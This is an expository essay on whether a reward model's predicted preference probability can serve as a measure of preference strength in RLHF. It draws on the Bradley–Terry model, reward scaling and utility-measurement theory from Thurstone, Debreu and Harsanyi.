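# Can a classifier's confidence stand in for how strongly a preference holds?

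## How a preference classifier is trained and turned into a reward

Developers of language models can rarely write down a formula for a good answer, so they have people or other AI models compare two outputs and pick the better one. A second model, the preference classifier, learns to predict those picks. Developers then train the language model using the classifier's output as the reward. They often use the predicted probability rather than just the predicted pick, so a prediction made with probability 0.95 produces a higher reward than one made with 0.70.

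In a comparison from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback, a user asks who the South African president is. One answer names Jacob Zuma, and the other names Cyril Ramaphosa and warns that the information may be out of date. The human judge preferred the Ramaphosa answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), uses this pair as its running example. An invented second pair consists of two cover letters for the same job, one a little tighter than the other. Suppose a classifier gives the Ramaphosa answer a 0.95 chance of winning its comparison and the tighter letter a 0.70 chance. Should the language model get a larger reward for getting the president right than for tightening the letter, and how much larger? The higher confidence might mean that the Ramaphosa answer is better by a wide margin, or it might mean only that most judges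 agree or that the two answers are easy to tell apart. To decide which, we need to know how the classifier arrives at its confidence and how training uses it.

### From picks to probabilities

A pairwise label consists of a prompt, a chosen output and a rejected output, so it doesn't record how much better the chosen output is. Annotators sometimes grade this difference, but in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) describes the most common practice as reducing such grades to "chosen" and "rejected". Splitting a ranking into pairs also discards how far apart the outputs were ranked. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that labelers for OpenAI's InstructGPT ranked between four and nine outputs per prompt. A ranking of nine yields 36 pairs, and the pair of best and worst is recorded in the same form as the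 pair of best and second best.

The classifier usually starts as a language model, which processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for each possible next token. Developers replace the final layer, which produces these probabilities, with a small layer that outputs a single number, the score r(x, y) of output y for prompt x. A model that scores outputs this way is called a reward model.

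Two functions convert between scores and probabilities. The sigmoid, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns any number into a probability. Zero becomes 0.5, large positive numbers give values near 1, and large negative numbers give values near 0. The logit, ln(p/(1 − p)), is the sigmoid's inverse and equals the natural logarithm of the odds. A probability of 0.95 means odds of 19 to 1 and a logit of 2.94, while 0.70 means odds of 7 to 3 and a logit of 0.85.

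The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assigns each item a positive strength s and sets the chance that a judge picks A over B at s(A)/(s(A) + s(B)). Writing each strength as the exponential of a score, s = e^r, gives the form in use today:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big)$$

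The difference r(A) − r(B), called the reward gap, equals the logit of the predicted preference under this model. The gap is therefore 2.94 for the president pair and 0.85 for the letter pair. Liu and colleagues point out that if the score is a weighted sum of features that the language model has extracted from the text, fitting it amounts to ordinary logistic regression on the difference between two feature vectors.

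Training adjusts the scores to lower the cross-entropy loss, which for each labelled pair is

$$-\ln \sigma\big(r(\text{chosen}) - r(\text{rejected})\big)$$

The president pair, at a confidence of 0.95, has a loss of 0.05 if the judge picks Ramaphosa and 3.00 if the judge picks Zuma. The letter pair, at 0.70, has a loss of 0.36 if the judge picks the tighter letter and 1.20 otherwise. Because confident mistakes add so much loss, high confidence lowers the average loss only when judges mostly agree. If 70 of 100 judges choose the tighter letter, the average loss is lowest when the predicted probability is exactly 0.70. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), which describes the same method for image generators, states the general result that minimizing the loss moves predicted win probabilities toward the win rates in the data. The classifier therefore learns to estimate how often judges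 choose one output over another. Treating a gap in scores as a measure of how much better one output is requires a further argument about why people choose inconsistently.

The preference data are noisy. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Its reward models predicted the choices of labelers whose data they were trained on with 72.4% accuracy, and those of held-out labelers with 69.6% accuracy.

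### Why the scores have no fixed zero

Adding 5 to the score of every output for one prompt doesn't change the gaps between the scores, so the predicted probabilities and the loss stay the same. The labels therefore don't determine where zero lies, and the amount added can differ from prompt to prompt. If the Ramaphosa answer scores 4 and the tighter letter scores 1, the Ramaphosa answer isn't necessarily the better piece of work, because no judge compared a fact about South Africa with a cover letter. InstructGPT's developers set zero by convention, shifting the scores before reinforcement learning so that answers written by their labelers averaged 0.

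Doubling every gap between scores changes the loss, because it moves a prediction of 0.70 to 0.84 and one of 0.95 to 0.997. The data therefore constrain the size of a gap, though they don't determine where the scores sit on the scale.

### What the language model maximizes

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, the language model under training is called the policy, written π: for each prompt it gives a probability to every possible output. Training samples outputs from the policy, scores them, and changes the policy so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. Since the reward model is only an approximation, developers also charge the policy for moving away from a reference model, usually a copy from before this stage. The objective is

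$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta \, \mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big)\big]$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence in the second term is the average of ln(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over outputs that the policy produces. It is zero when the policy and the reference model assign the same probabilities, and it grows as the policy puts more probability on outputs that the reference model rarely produces. A larger weight β penalizes this divergence more heavily.

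This objective has an exact solution, which *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) states: the best policy gives each output a probability proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). Dividing the expression for A by the one for B shows what a reward gap buys:

$$\frac{\pi^*(A|x)}{\pi^*(B|x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B|x)} \cdot \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,A) - r(x,B)}{\beta}\right)$$

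A constant added to all scores for a prompt cancels here as well, so the arbitrary zero point doesn't matter. The gap between two scores does matter, because it appears in an exponent. With β = 1, the gap for the president pair multiplies the odds of the Ramaphosa answer over the Zuma answer by 19, and the gap for the letter pair multiplies the odds of the tighter letter by 2.3. Halving β weakens the penalty and raises these factors to 361 and 5.4, so a modest difference in confidence produces a large difference in behavior.

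### Logits, probabilities and log-probabilities

A developer can use the raw score as the reward, or compare each output with a fixed reference response to the same prompt and reward the probability of beating it, or the logarithm of that probability. The logit, the probability and the log-probability all rise together, so they rank outputs identically, but the gaps between the rewards are very different.

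| Probability of beating the reference response | Logit | Probability rescaled to run from −1 to 1 (2p − 1) | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.40 | −0.357 |
| 0.95 | 2.94 | 0.90 | −0.051 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.98 | −0.010 |
| 0.999 | 6.91 | 0.998 | −0.001 |

Going from 0.99 to 0.999 adds slightly more reward than going from 0.70 to 0.95 on the logit scale, but almost nothing on the other two scales. With β = 1, training on logits multiplies the odds of the 0.999 output over the 0.99 output by about 10, while training on log-probabilities multiplies them by about 1.01. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) contrasts the same two factors to argue against using raw scores. If the reference response is already good, a person would see little difference between two outputs that both beat it easily, and a learned model probably can't rank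 them reliably either. So how much more reward 0.95 should get than 0.70 depends on the scale, even before considering what the confidence means.

Some classifiers are trained on labels for single items rather than on comparisons. Lambert describes outcome reward models, which learn from solutions marked correct or incorrect and output a probability that the final answer is right, and process reward models, which grade each step of a chain of reasoning. Their logits have a natural zero, where "good" and "bad" are equally probable, which a pairwise reward model lacks. But a classifier of this kind can give two correct proofs a 0.99 chance of being correct without indicating which one a reader would prefer. Its confidence is about whether an item belongs to a class, so treating it as a degree of preference takes an extra step. *TLCR* (2024) takes that step for individual tokens by converting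 the classifier's probability p into a reward of 2p − 1.

### One reward at the end, or one for every token

The reward is usually sparse. The policy writes a whole response, the reward model scores it once, and that score is assigned to the last token. Every earlier token gets zero reward, apart from the KL penalty, which many implementations apply token by token. Lambert notes that, for this reason, RLHF normally treats the complete response as a single action. A letter with one clumsy sentence gets a single middling score, so training needs many samples to identify which words were at fault.

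A dense reward comes at many steps, such as after every token or every line of reasoning, and the policy maximizes the sum. This shows more directly which sentence is clumsy. But adding a positive constant c to every token's reward raises the total for a response of n tokens by c · n, so longer responses gain more and the constant no longer cancels. A dense reward made from a classifier's confidence therefore depends on where the developer puts zero as well as on how the values are spaced.

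### Why the size of the reward matters

Some uses of a reward model depend only on the order of its scores. In best-of-N sampling, for example, the language model writes N outputs and the system returns the one with the highest score. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a reward model that ranks every pair correctly is always optimal for this purpose, however it spaces its scores.

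Training a policy is different because every prompt shares the same weights, so an update that helps on one prompt can hurt on another. Suppose each of the two example prompts has only two possible answers, and an update makes the Ramaphosa answer 10 percentage points more likely and the tighter letter 20 points less likely. With logit gaps of 2.94 and 0.85, expected reward changes by 0.294 − 0.169, a gain of about 0.12. If each answer's reward is instead its probability of winning, the gaps are 0.90 and 0.40 and the gain shrinks to 0.01. If the better answer gets 1 and the worse one 0, the same update lowers expected reward by 0.10. The classifier ranks both pairs the same way in all three cases, but the relative sizes of the reward gaps determine whether the update raises or lowers expected reward.

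Trades of this kind appear in practice. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, followed 100 validation examples through a run of direct preference optimization, a method that trains the policy on labelled pairs without a separate reward model. Average loss fell, but 27% of the prompts ended with a higher loss. A higher loss on one validation pair is weak evidence of a worse response, since the pair's single label may be a fluke. Still, the result fits their point that training makes trade-offs between prompts whether or not anyone has supplied data on how to make them.

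The spacing of scores within a prompt also affects how fast the policy learns. Razin and colleagues study reward variance, the spread of rewards over the outputs the policy is likely to produce. They prove a lower bound on the time needed to raise expected reward by a given amount. This bound scales with the variance to the power −1/3, so it grows as the variance shrinks. In their main experiment, they took a strong reward model as the true standard and built a copy that kept every ranking but separated the outputs less. A language model with 2.8 billion parameters improved more slowly by the true standard when trained on this perfectly accurate copy than when trained on less accurate reward models with a wider spread. The researchers had put all the rewards on a common scale, so differences in units don't explain the result. The result applies to short runs. With longer training on the inaccurate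 models, the true reward leveled off sooner and could fall.

The training algorithm may discard some of this information. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which is often used to train reasoning models, samples several outputs per prompt, subtracts their mean reward from each reward, and divides by the standard deviation. With two outputs per prompt, the division gives the president pair and the letter pair identical values, so the difference between 0.95 and 0.70 disappears. With more outputs, the division preserves the relative spacing of rewards within a prompt but removes differences in scale between prompts. Lambert describes a variant, Dr. GRPO, that omits the division, so prompts with wide gaps between the classifier's scores again affect the policy more than prompts with narrow gaps.

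## What it can mean for a preference to be strong

A larger reward gap pushes the policy harder, so the gap ought to reflect something about the preference behind it. People usually call that something strength, but they use the word for at least four quantities. Take two outputs, A and B:

- *Intensity* is how much better A is than B for one judge. It is a difference in utility, u(A) − u(B), where utility is a number that is higher for outputs the judge prefers.
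- *Consistency* is how often the same judge would pick A if the question came up again and again.
- The *agreement rate* is the share of judges who prefer A to B.
- *Certainty* is how sure an observer is, on the evidence so far, that A is the preferred output. With many judges, "preferred" here means preferred by most of them.

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim et al., 2025) defines the strength of a preference as its intensity. It treats agreement among annotators and the time they take to answer as noisy signals of intensity, because other factors also influence them.

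### Three pairs of answers

Whitfill and Slocum describe two pairs of answers that show how intensity differs from other kinds of preference strength. In the first pair, the answers are identical except for an obvious spelling error in one of them. In the second, one answer gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerously wrong medical advice. Judges would almost always pick the better answer in both pairs, although the medical error matters far more.

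A third pair, invented here, answers a question about restoring a deleted database. The long answer explains every step, and the short one gives a single command. Of the judges, 55% are newcomers who need the explanation, and 45% are experienced users who want the command at once. Every judge is sure of their choice and cares a lot about it.

| Quantity | With or without a spelling error | Safe or dangerous medical advice | Long or short answer |
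|---|---|---|---|
| Intensity | Small | Very large | Large, in opposite directions |
| Consistency | Near 100% | Near 100% | Near 100% for each judge |
| Agreement rate | Near 100% | Near 100% | 55% for the long answer |
| Certainty | Near 100% after a few votes | Near 100% after a few votes | 55% after one vote for the long answer, 88% after 100 votes, near 100% after 1,000 |

The last cell assumes an observer who knows that judges split 55 to 45 but starts with no idea which answer is ahead. Each vote for the long answer multiplies the odds that it is ahead by 55/45, and each vote for the short answer divides them by the same factor. If 100 votes split 55 to 45 for the long answer, its ten-vote lead makes the odds about 7.4 to 1. The votes make the observer surer without changing any judge's preference.

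The spelling and medical columns differ only in intensity, so the other three quantities don't determine intensity. Intensity doesn't determine agreement, because judges care a great deal about both the medical pair and the database pair but disagree only about the database pair.

Consistency and agreement are harder to tell apart, because a lack of either can produce the same split in votes. Suppose all 100 judges slightly prefer the tighter of the two cover letters from the previous section, but each overlooks the difference and picks the other letter in three readings out of ten. Agreement is then 100% and consistency 70%. If instead 70 judges always prefer the tighter letter and 30 always prefer the other, agreement is 70% and consistency 100%. Taking one vote from each judge gives a split of about 70 to 30 in both cases, so a predicted probability of 0.70 could reflect either. Alós-Ferrer,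 Fehr and Netzer (2018) explain in *Time Will Tell* that economists use the same models of random choice for an individual's errors of perception, for passing changes of taste and for lasting differences between people.

In these models, a majority of one judge's choices may not reveal even the direction of the preference, unless we assume something about the noise. Suppose the tighter letter strikes a judge as better by 1 unit in seven readings out of ten, and as worse by 4 in the other three. The judge picks the tighter letter 70% of the time, but the other letter is better by 0.5 on average, and the models treat that average as the judge's underlying preference.

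### What it takes to measure intensity

A ranking doesn't show how far apart the options are. If a judge ranks a safe medical answer above a vague one and the vague one above a dangerous one, utilities of 3, 2 and 1 fit the ranking, and so do 100, 2 and 1. Economists in the early twentieth century found that they could build the theory of consumer demand on rankings alone, and many came to treat a preference as nothing more than a ranking. Baccelli and Mongin (2016), in *Choice-based cardinal utility*, call this position ordinalism. On this view, a person can prefer hot chocolate to coffee, but it makes no sense to say that this preference is stronger than their preference for tea over herbal tea.

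Comparisons of that second kind make intensity measurable. Suppes and Winet (1955), in *An Axiomatization of Utility Based on the Notion of Utility Differences*, start with two relations. One ranks alternatives, and the other ranks pairs of alternatives by how far apart they are in preference. Eleven axioms constrain the two relations. Both must be complete and transitive, and neighboring differences must add up in an orderly way. Any two alternatives must have a midpoint between them. It must also be possible to divide any large difference into a finite number of equal steps, each no bigger than a given small difference. Suppes and Winet prove that a utility function u then exists for which

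$$|u(x) - u(y)| \le |u(z) - u(w)|$$

holds exactly when the difference in preference between x and y is no greater than the one between z and w. Any other function that does this has the form a·u + b, with a positive. The zero and the unit are therefore arbitrary, but the ratio of two differences is not. If the gap between safe and dangerous advice contains 500 steps the size of the spelling gap, it is 500 times as large on every such scale.

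The scale is unique only after we decide that differences will represent intensity. Baccelli and Mongin point out that if we replace u with e^u, ratios of the new numbers order the pairs just as differences of the old ones did. Bradley–Terry strengths s and scores r are related in the same way, since s = e^r.

To collect such comparisons, Suppes and Winet imagine giving a housewife a toaster and a waxer, then letting her trade either the toaster for a waffle iron or the waxer for a blender. Her choice shows which improvement is larger. The same test works for answers. An experimenter could give a user the misspelled answer and the dangerous medical answer, and offer to correct one. A user who chooses to have the medical answer corrected shows that correcting it is the larger improvement. The method assumes that the value of one correction doesn't depend on whether the other is made, which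 Suppes and Winet note an experiment could check. It also needs many alternatives, since six appliances are too few to satisfy the axioms.

Baccelli and Mongin compare this method with two others, choice frequencies and gambles, and conclude that only exchanges reveal differences in preference without further assumptions. Against choice frequencies they cite a counterexample from the statistician Leonard Savage. A boy wavers between a pony and a plain bicycle, slightly favoring the pony. He also wavers between the pony and a fancy bicycle, slightly favoring the bicycle. Between the two bicycles he takes the fancy one without hesitation. If each slight preference means choosing one option 55% of the time, each Bradley–Terry gap is 0.20. Utility differences have to add up, so the bicycles should be 0.40 apart. The boy should then take the fancy one only 60% of the time, which doesn't match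 his unhesitating choice.

The strength of preferences can also be compared by what a person would pay to satisfy them. Suppes and Winet consider a person who owns two goods and can pay to replace either with something better. If the person would pay at least as much for one replacement as for the other, that replacement adds at least as much utility. This requires only that payments rise with utility differences, so if a user would pay $10 to correct the medical answer and $1 to correct the spelling, we can conclude that the first preference is stronger, but not that it is ten times as strong. Whitfill and Slocum treat willingness to pay as proportional to strength, which requires every extra dollar to be worth the same to the judge.

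### Do risky choices measure intensity?

Gambles seem to do the job without money. Offer a user two bets on a fair coin. The first pays the safe medical answer on heads and the misspelled answer on tails. The second pays the dangerous medical answer on heads and the correctly spelled answer on tails. If the user ranks bets by expected utility and takes the first, then

$$\tfrac12 u(\text{safe}) + \tfrac12 u(\text{misspelled}) > \tfrac12 u(\text{dangerous}) + \tfrac12 u(\text{correct})$$

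and rearranging gives

$$u(\text{safe}) - u(\text{dangerous}) > u(\text{correct}) - u(\text{misspelled}).$$

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the general result in the 1940s. If a person's preferences among lotteries satisfy certain axioms, there is a utility function whose expected value ranks the lotteries as the person does, and only its zero and unit are arbitrary. The most distinctive axiom, independence, requires that mixing each of two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportions, does not change their order.

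Other probabilities give the sizes of the gaps. Suppose the safe medical answer has utility 1 and the dangerous one has utility 0. If a user is indifferent between a vague answer for certain and a lottery with a 90% chance of the safe answer and a 10% chance of the dangerous one, the vague answer has utility 0.9. That puts it nine times as far from the dangerous answer as from the safe one. But a user who dislikes gambling might also be indifferent while considering the vague answer only slightly better than halfway between the other two. The axioms constrain how people choose among lotteries, not how much better they consider one answer than another. For this reason, Baccelli and Mongin hold that, without additional axioms, these numbers describe attitudes to risk.

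In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi applied such numbers to a group of people and an impartial observer, all of whom rank lotteries in line with the axioms. He showed that if the observer must prefer whatever everyone in the group prefers, the observer's utility must be a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities. Harsanyi took this as a justification of utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total well-being.

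Amartya Sen objected that the sum adds numbers that predict choices under uncertainty, and that nobody has to accept those numbers as measures of well-being. John Weymark developed the objection further. If each person's expected utility, and the observer's, is replaced by e raised to the power of that utility, every ranking of lotteries stays the same but an unweighted sum becomes a product. The rankings alone therefore give no reason to privilege addition. In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, Weymark examines two repairs. He argues that one fails to justify privileging the original utilities, and that the other, from the philosopher John Broome, relies on a separate relation of strength of preference, which the gambles were supposed to make unnecessary.

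Harsanyi replied that Sen would still evaluate policies by summing these utilities and would only refuse to call them welfare. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, defends Harsanyi on the ground that "how much better" had no settled quantitative meaning before decision theory. She compares this to a shipment of cubic packages, where everyone can tell which of two cubes is bigger, but "twice as big" could refer to the side, the face or the volume. Harsanyi was free to choose a precise meaning for well-being, just as a packer may measure cubes by volume. The defense is weaker if people can already compare differences directly, as when they choose which answer to correct, because those comparisons might conflict with the ones inferred from gambles.

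Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) give a formal defense in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem* that allows for an independent measure of well-being. They assume an observer who already has such a measure, ranks riskless outcomes by its sum across people, and can extend this ranking to lotteries in a way that meets Harsanyi's conditions. Under some technical assumptions, the independent measure must then match the utilities from risky choices, except for the choice of zero point and unit. This gives Sen the separate concept of well-being he asked for, but it depends on the extension being possible, which a utilitarian who thinks risk calls for extra caution can deny.

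Part of this dispute doesn't matter for training a language model. A policy gives each output a probability, so a choice between policies is a choice between lotteries. Whitfill and Slocum therefore start from a developer's preferences over whole models and assume these preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. A reward that represents those preferences is the right one to maximize on average, even if it partly reflects the developer's attitude to risk. Sen's objection applies again when the developer treats the same numbers as benefits to users and adds them up.

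### Which decisions need which quantity

Choosing between gambles requires knowing how strong a person's preferences are, as well as how they rank the outcomes. Kaufmann and colleagues give the example of a system choosing between an action that is usually good but occasionally catastrophic and one that is always mediocre. Suppose one way of answering medical questions gives the safe answer 99% of the time and the dangerous one 1% of the time, while another always gives the vague answer. A user who would accept a 10% risk of the dangerous answer should get the first, and a user who would accept at most a 0.5% risk should get the second. Both users rank the three answers in the same order, and both could do so with perfect consistency.

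Making trade-offs between prompts also requires knowing how strong each preference is. Suppose a developer can deploy only one of two models. One gives safe medical advice but makes the spelling error, and the other spells correctly but gives the dangerous advice. Each model wins one pairwise comparison, and the labels would be the same whether the developer cared more about safety or spelling, so no method can work out the right choice from them alone. Whitfill and Slocum prove more generally that no algorithm that sees only such labels can select the developer's preferred model for every possible preference and every set of available models.

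To represent a population, a developer needs to know the agreement rate. Suppose the spelling correction is worth 1 unit to everyone, while each judge of the database answers gains 10 units from getting the preferred one. The average advantage of the long answer is 0.55 × 10 − 0.45 × 10, which is also 1 unit. Average intensity is therefore the same for a small improvement that everyone wants and a default that serves 45% of users badly. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to the votes gives the database pair a gap of only 0.20. Averaging also requires a common unit across judges, which measuring each judge's utility separately doesn't provide. The agreement rate doesn't require one, and a developer can see from it that a single default will leave many people dissatisfied.

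Certainty is the relevant measure when deciding whether to collect more labels. The observer would learn almost nothing from another vote on the spelling pair, but 100 votes on the database pair would help a great deal in showing which answer most judges want. Even with 1,000 votes, however, the observer couldn't predict the next judge's pick with more than 55% accuracy without knowing whether that judge is a newcomer. For the cover letters, asking the same judges twice would be more useful. They will all repeat their first pick if the 70 to 30 split comes from lasting disagreement, but only 58% of them will if it comes from independent lapses of attention.

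## The argument that choice frequency measures strength

A judge who finds two answers nearly equal will waver between them, and a judge who finds one much better will rarely pick the other. If the chance of picking the better answer rises with the size of the difference in a known way, a developer can work backwards from how often judges pick an answer to how much better they find it. This is the best case for reading a classifier's confidence as preference strength. It has four premises:

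1. Each choice compares two utilities, with random noise added to the comparison.
2. The noise has the same symmetric distribution for every pair of outputs.
3. The data show how often judges would pick each output of a pair.
4. The classifier's probability equals that frequency.

Economists call a model that meets the first premise a random utility model. A judge picks A when u(A) − u(B) plus the noise comes out above zero, and the noise averages zero. A model that also meets the second premise is Fechnerian, after Gustav Fechner, who founded the experimental study of sensation. Let F(z) be the chance that noise of standard size falls below z, and let s be the noise scale, which says how large the noise is. Then

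$$P(A \text{ picked over } B) = F\!\left(\frac{u(A)-u(B)}{s}\right)$$

If F is the sigmoid, the logit of this probability equals (u(A) − u(B))/s. Since s is the same for every pair, it only sets the unit. With logits of 2.94 and 0.85, the preference in the president pair is 3.5 times as strong as the one in the letter pair. The reward gap would then be what a developer needs to make trade-offs between prompts.

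### From Fechner to Debreu

Fechner wanted a scale for sensations. If people can tell 102 grams from 100 as often as they can tell 204 from 200, his approach counts the two differences in felt heaviness as equal. Davidson and Marschak (1958), in *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory*, repeat an old adage from this tradition that differences people notice equally often are equal, unless people notice them always or never.

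In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone extended the method to qualities that have no physical measure. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, each item produces a reaction that varies from one occasion to the next, and the judge compares the two reactions. The distance between the items' typical reactions is

$$S_1 - S_2 = x_{12}\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 - 2 r_{12}\sigma_1\sigma_2}$$

x₁₂ is the observed proportion of picks converted to standard deviations of a normal curve, so 0.75 becomes 0.67. The two σ terms are the spreads of the reactions, and r₁₂ is the correlation between the reactions. If all the spreads are equal and the reactions are uncorrelated, the square root is the same for every pair and x₁₂ alone measures the distance. Thurstone called this simplification Case V. *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences* applied Case V to a group of people who each gave one judgment,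 so its proportions reflect how much people agreed with each other, not how much one person wavered.

Bradley and Terry's 1952 model replaced the normal curve with the sigmoid. In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce derived the same formula from the axiom that the ratio between the chances of picking A and picking B stays the same whatever other options are available.

*Stochastic Choice and Cardinal Utility* (1958), by the economist Gerard Debreu, derives utility differences from choice frequencies without assuming a formula for the noise. Davidson and Marschak set out Debreu's conditions, and the main one is the quadruple condition. If a person picks a over b at least as often as c over d, that person must also pick a over c at least as often as b over d. This follows if higher frequencies reflect larger utility differences, because u(a) − u(b) ≥ u(c) − u(d) rearranges to u(a) − u(c) ≥ u(b)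 − u(d). Debreu also requires that the options be plentiful and that the frequencies vary continuously. Under these conditions, there is a utility function for which a higher frequency always goes with a larger utility difference, and only its zero and unit are arbitrary.

These conditions can fail, which makes the theory testable. For example, if judges pick A over B 60% of the time and B over C 70% of the time, then under the theory they must pick A over C at least 70% of the time.

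### How much depends on the link

The function F links utility differences to choice frequencies. Debreu's theorem allows its shape to be estimated from data, but a developer who uses logits has already chosen the sigmoid. F could also be Thurstone's normal curve or a straight line. The straight line is correct if the noise is uniform, and it makes strength proportional to the probability's distance from one half. The table shows how many times stronger the first preference is than the second under each of these three functions.

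| Frequencies compared | Sigmoid (logits) | Normal curve | Distance from one half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 and 0.75 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| 0.95 and 0.70 | 3.5 | 3.1 | 2.3 |
| 0.99 and 0.75 | 4.2 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| 0.999 and 0.75 | 6.3 | 4.6 | 2.0 |

Comparing options in a chain can distinguish the link functions, because utility differences add up. Suppose A beats B 75% of the time, and B beats C 75% of the time. A should then beat C 90.0% of the time under the sigmoid, 91.1% under the normal curve and 100% under the straight line. A few dozen votes on A against C would usually be enough to distinguish the straight line from the other two. Separating the sigmoid from the normal curve by two standard errors would take about 2,800 votes, even if the developer already knew the 75% figures exactly.

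At moderate choice frequencies, it is hard to test whether the sigmoid or the normal curve fits better, but the choice between them matters little. It matters most for the classifier's most confident predictions, where the reward gaps are also largest.

### Is there a utility behind the wavering?

Baccelli and Mongin object to the first premise. Debreu's conditions mention only frequencies of choice, so the theorem yields numbers whose differences order those frequencies. It does not imply that anyone compares how much better one option is than another. Baccelli and Mongin add that theorists developed these models for people who either have no stable ranking of the options or make mistakes in acting on one, and that it is strange to credit such people with an orderly ranking of preference differences.

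One reply is to treat strength as a theoretical quantity and judge it by its predictions. In *Probabilistic Choice Induced by Strength of Preference*, Cavagnaro and Regenwetter (2023) start from the premise that people are more likely to choose options they prefer more strongly, and work out what follows without assuming a sigmoid or normal curve.

There is also evidence that choice frequency tracks utility differences estimated from other choices. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues describe a 1951 experiment in which Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee offered people bets. Mosteller and Nogee estimated utilities only from bets that a person accepted about half the time, which left the remaining choices as a check. In those choices, people picked the option with the higher utility more often as the estimated difference grew.

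Davidson and Marschak derive a second check, which uses bets, from a stronger version of the quadruple condition. Suppose a person picks a over b more often than c over d. They are then offered two bets on a fair coin, one paying a or d and the other paying b or c. They should pick the first bet at least half the time. If this holds, choice frequencies and bets give the same ranking of the two differences, between a and b and between c and d. Baccelli and Mongin, who think bets reveal attitudes to risk, would not be satisfied, but the result would show that the frequencies help predict other choices.

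### Noise that differs from pair to pair

Suppose A is better than B by 1 unit in each of two pairs. Judges pick A 73% of the time in the first pair, where the noise scale is 1, and 98% of the time in the second, where it is 0.25. A developer reading the logits would conclude that the second preference is four times as strong.

Thurstone saw from the start that two pairs can have the same choice frequency but differ by unequal amounts. *Equally Often Noticed Differences* describes three specimens, A, B and C. The spread in perceived excellence is one and a half times as large for B as for A, and one and a half times as large for C as for B. People judge B better than A 71% of the time and C better than B 71% of the time, yet the distance between B and C is one and a half times the distance between A and B.

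A wrong assumption about noise can also change which theory the data support. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues cite a study by David Buschena and David Zilberman (2000) of choices between gambles. Under the assumption that noise was equal for every choice, the data favored alternatives to expected utility theory. When the noise was allowed to vary, none of the alternatives improved on expected utility theory.

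The noise in people's labels of language-model outputs varies with the person and the task. Liu and colleagues describe models that multiply each reward gap by a reliability parameter, which is higher for annotators whose picks follow the rewards more closely. Newer versions also let this parameter vary with the type of prompt, because an annotator may be more reliable on some subjects than on others.

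Noise also shrinks when two options have a lot in common. This explains Savage's example of the boy who wavers between a pony and either of two bicycles but always takes the fancier bicycle over the plain one. The boy's changing mood about bicycles raises or lowers both together, so it cancels when he compares them. Thurstone's full law can account for this with distances that still add up. For example, the boy's reactions to the three options could each have a spread of 1, with a correlation of 0.99 between the bicycles and none between either bicycle and the pony. If the pony lies midway between the bicycles, 0.18 from each, he takes the fancy bicycle over the pony 55% of the time and the pony over the plain bicycle 55% of the time, but the fancy bicycle over the plain one 99% of the time.

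Two answers that differ by one spelling error are like the two bicycles. A judge's feelings about tone, length or content apply equally to both, so even a trivial error decides the choice. Two very different answers have less in common, so judges may waver between them even when the difference in quality is larger. A classifier's high confidence may therefore reflect how similar two outputs are.

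The noise can be estimated along with the utilities, but this takes many comparisons among the same items. In *Stimulus Dispersions in the Method of Constant Stimuli*, Thurstone develops a way to do this and a criterion for deciding when it is enough to assume equal spreads. With n uncorrelated items, there are n(n − 1)/2 proportions to observe and 2n − 2 unknowns: a position and a spread for each item, minus two because the scale's zero and unit are arbitrary. Nine outputs for one prompt give 36 proportions for 16 unknowns, which is more than enough, but two outputs give only one proportion for two unknowns. If each pair can also have its own correlation, there are more unknowns than proportions however many items are compared.

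Comparisons between prompts are harder still. To test the quadruple condition on the president pair and the letter pair, someone would have to choose between the Ramaphosa answer and a cover letter, and preference datasets contain no such choices. If a model has a reliability parameter for each type of prompt, doubling one type's parameter and halving its reward gaps leaves every probability unchanged. Separating reliability from reward gaps requires a further assumption, such as that the same features of a text matter equally for all prompts. So a developer who takes a logit of 2.94 on one prompt to mean a preference 3.5 times as strong as a logit of 0.85 on another is assuming that both prompts have equal noise, which can't be checked from the labels.

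*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) presents a more flexible model, which learns a probability distribution over quality ratings for each response. The Bradley–Terry model is the special case in which every response has the same lopsided bell curve (a Gumbel distribution) and only the curve's position varies. The new model can give a wide distribution to an ambiguous response and a two-peaked distribution to one that divides annotators. An additional training method anchors the ratings with labels of "good", "normal" and "bad", which add information that comparisons lack. But the model treats the qualities of two responses as independent, so it leaves out the noise that similar responses share.

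### Noise that leans one way

Unequal noise distorts the measured size of a preference, and asymmetric noise can reverse its measured direction. In the earlier example, the tighter cover letter seems better by 1 unit in 70% of readings and worse by 4 units in the rest. The other letter is better by 0.5 units on average, so the logit of 0.85 in favor of the tighter letter has both the wrong sign and the wrong size.

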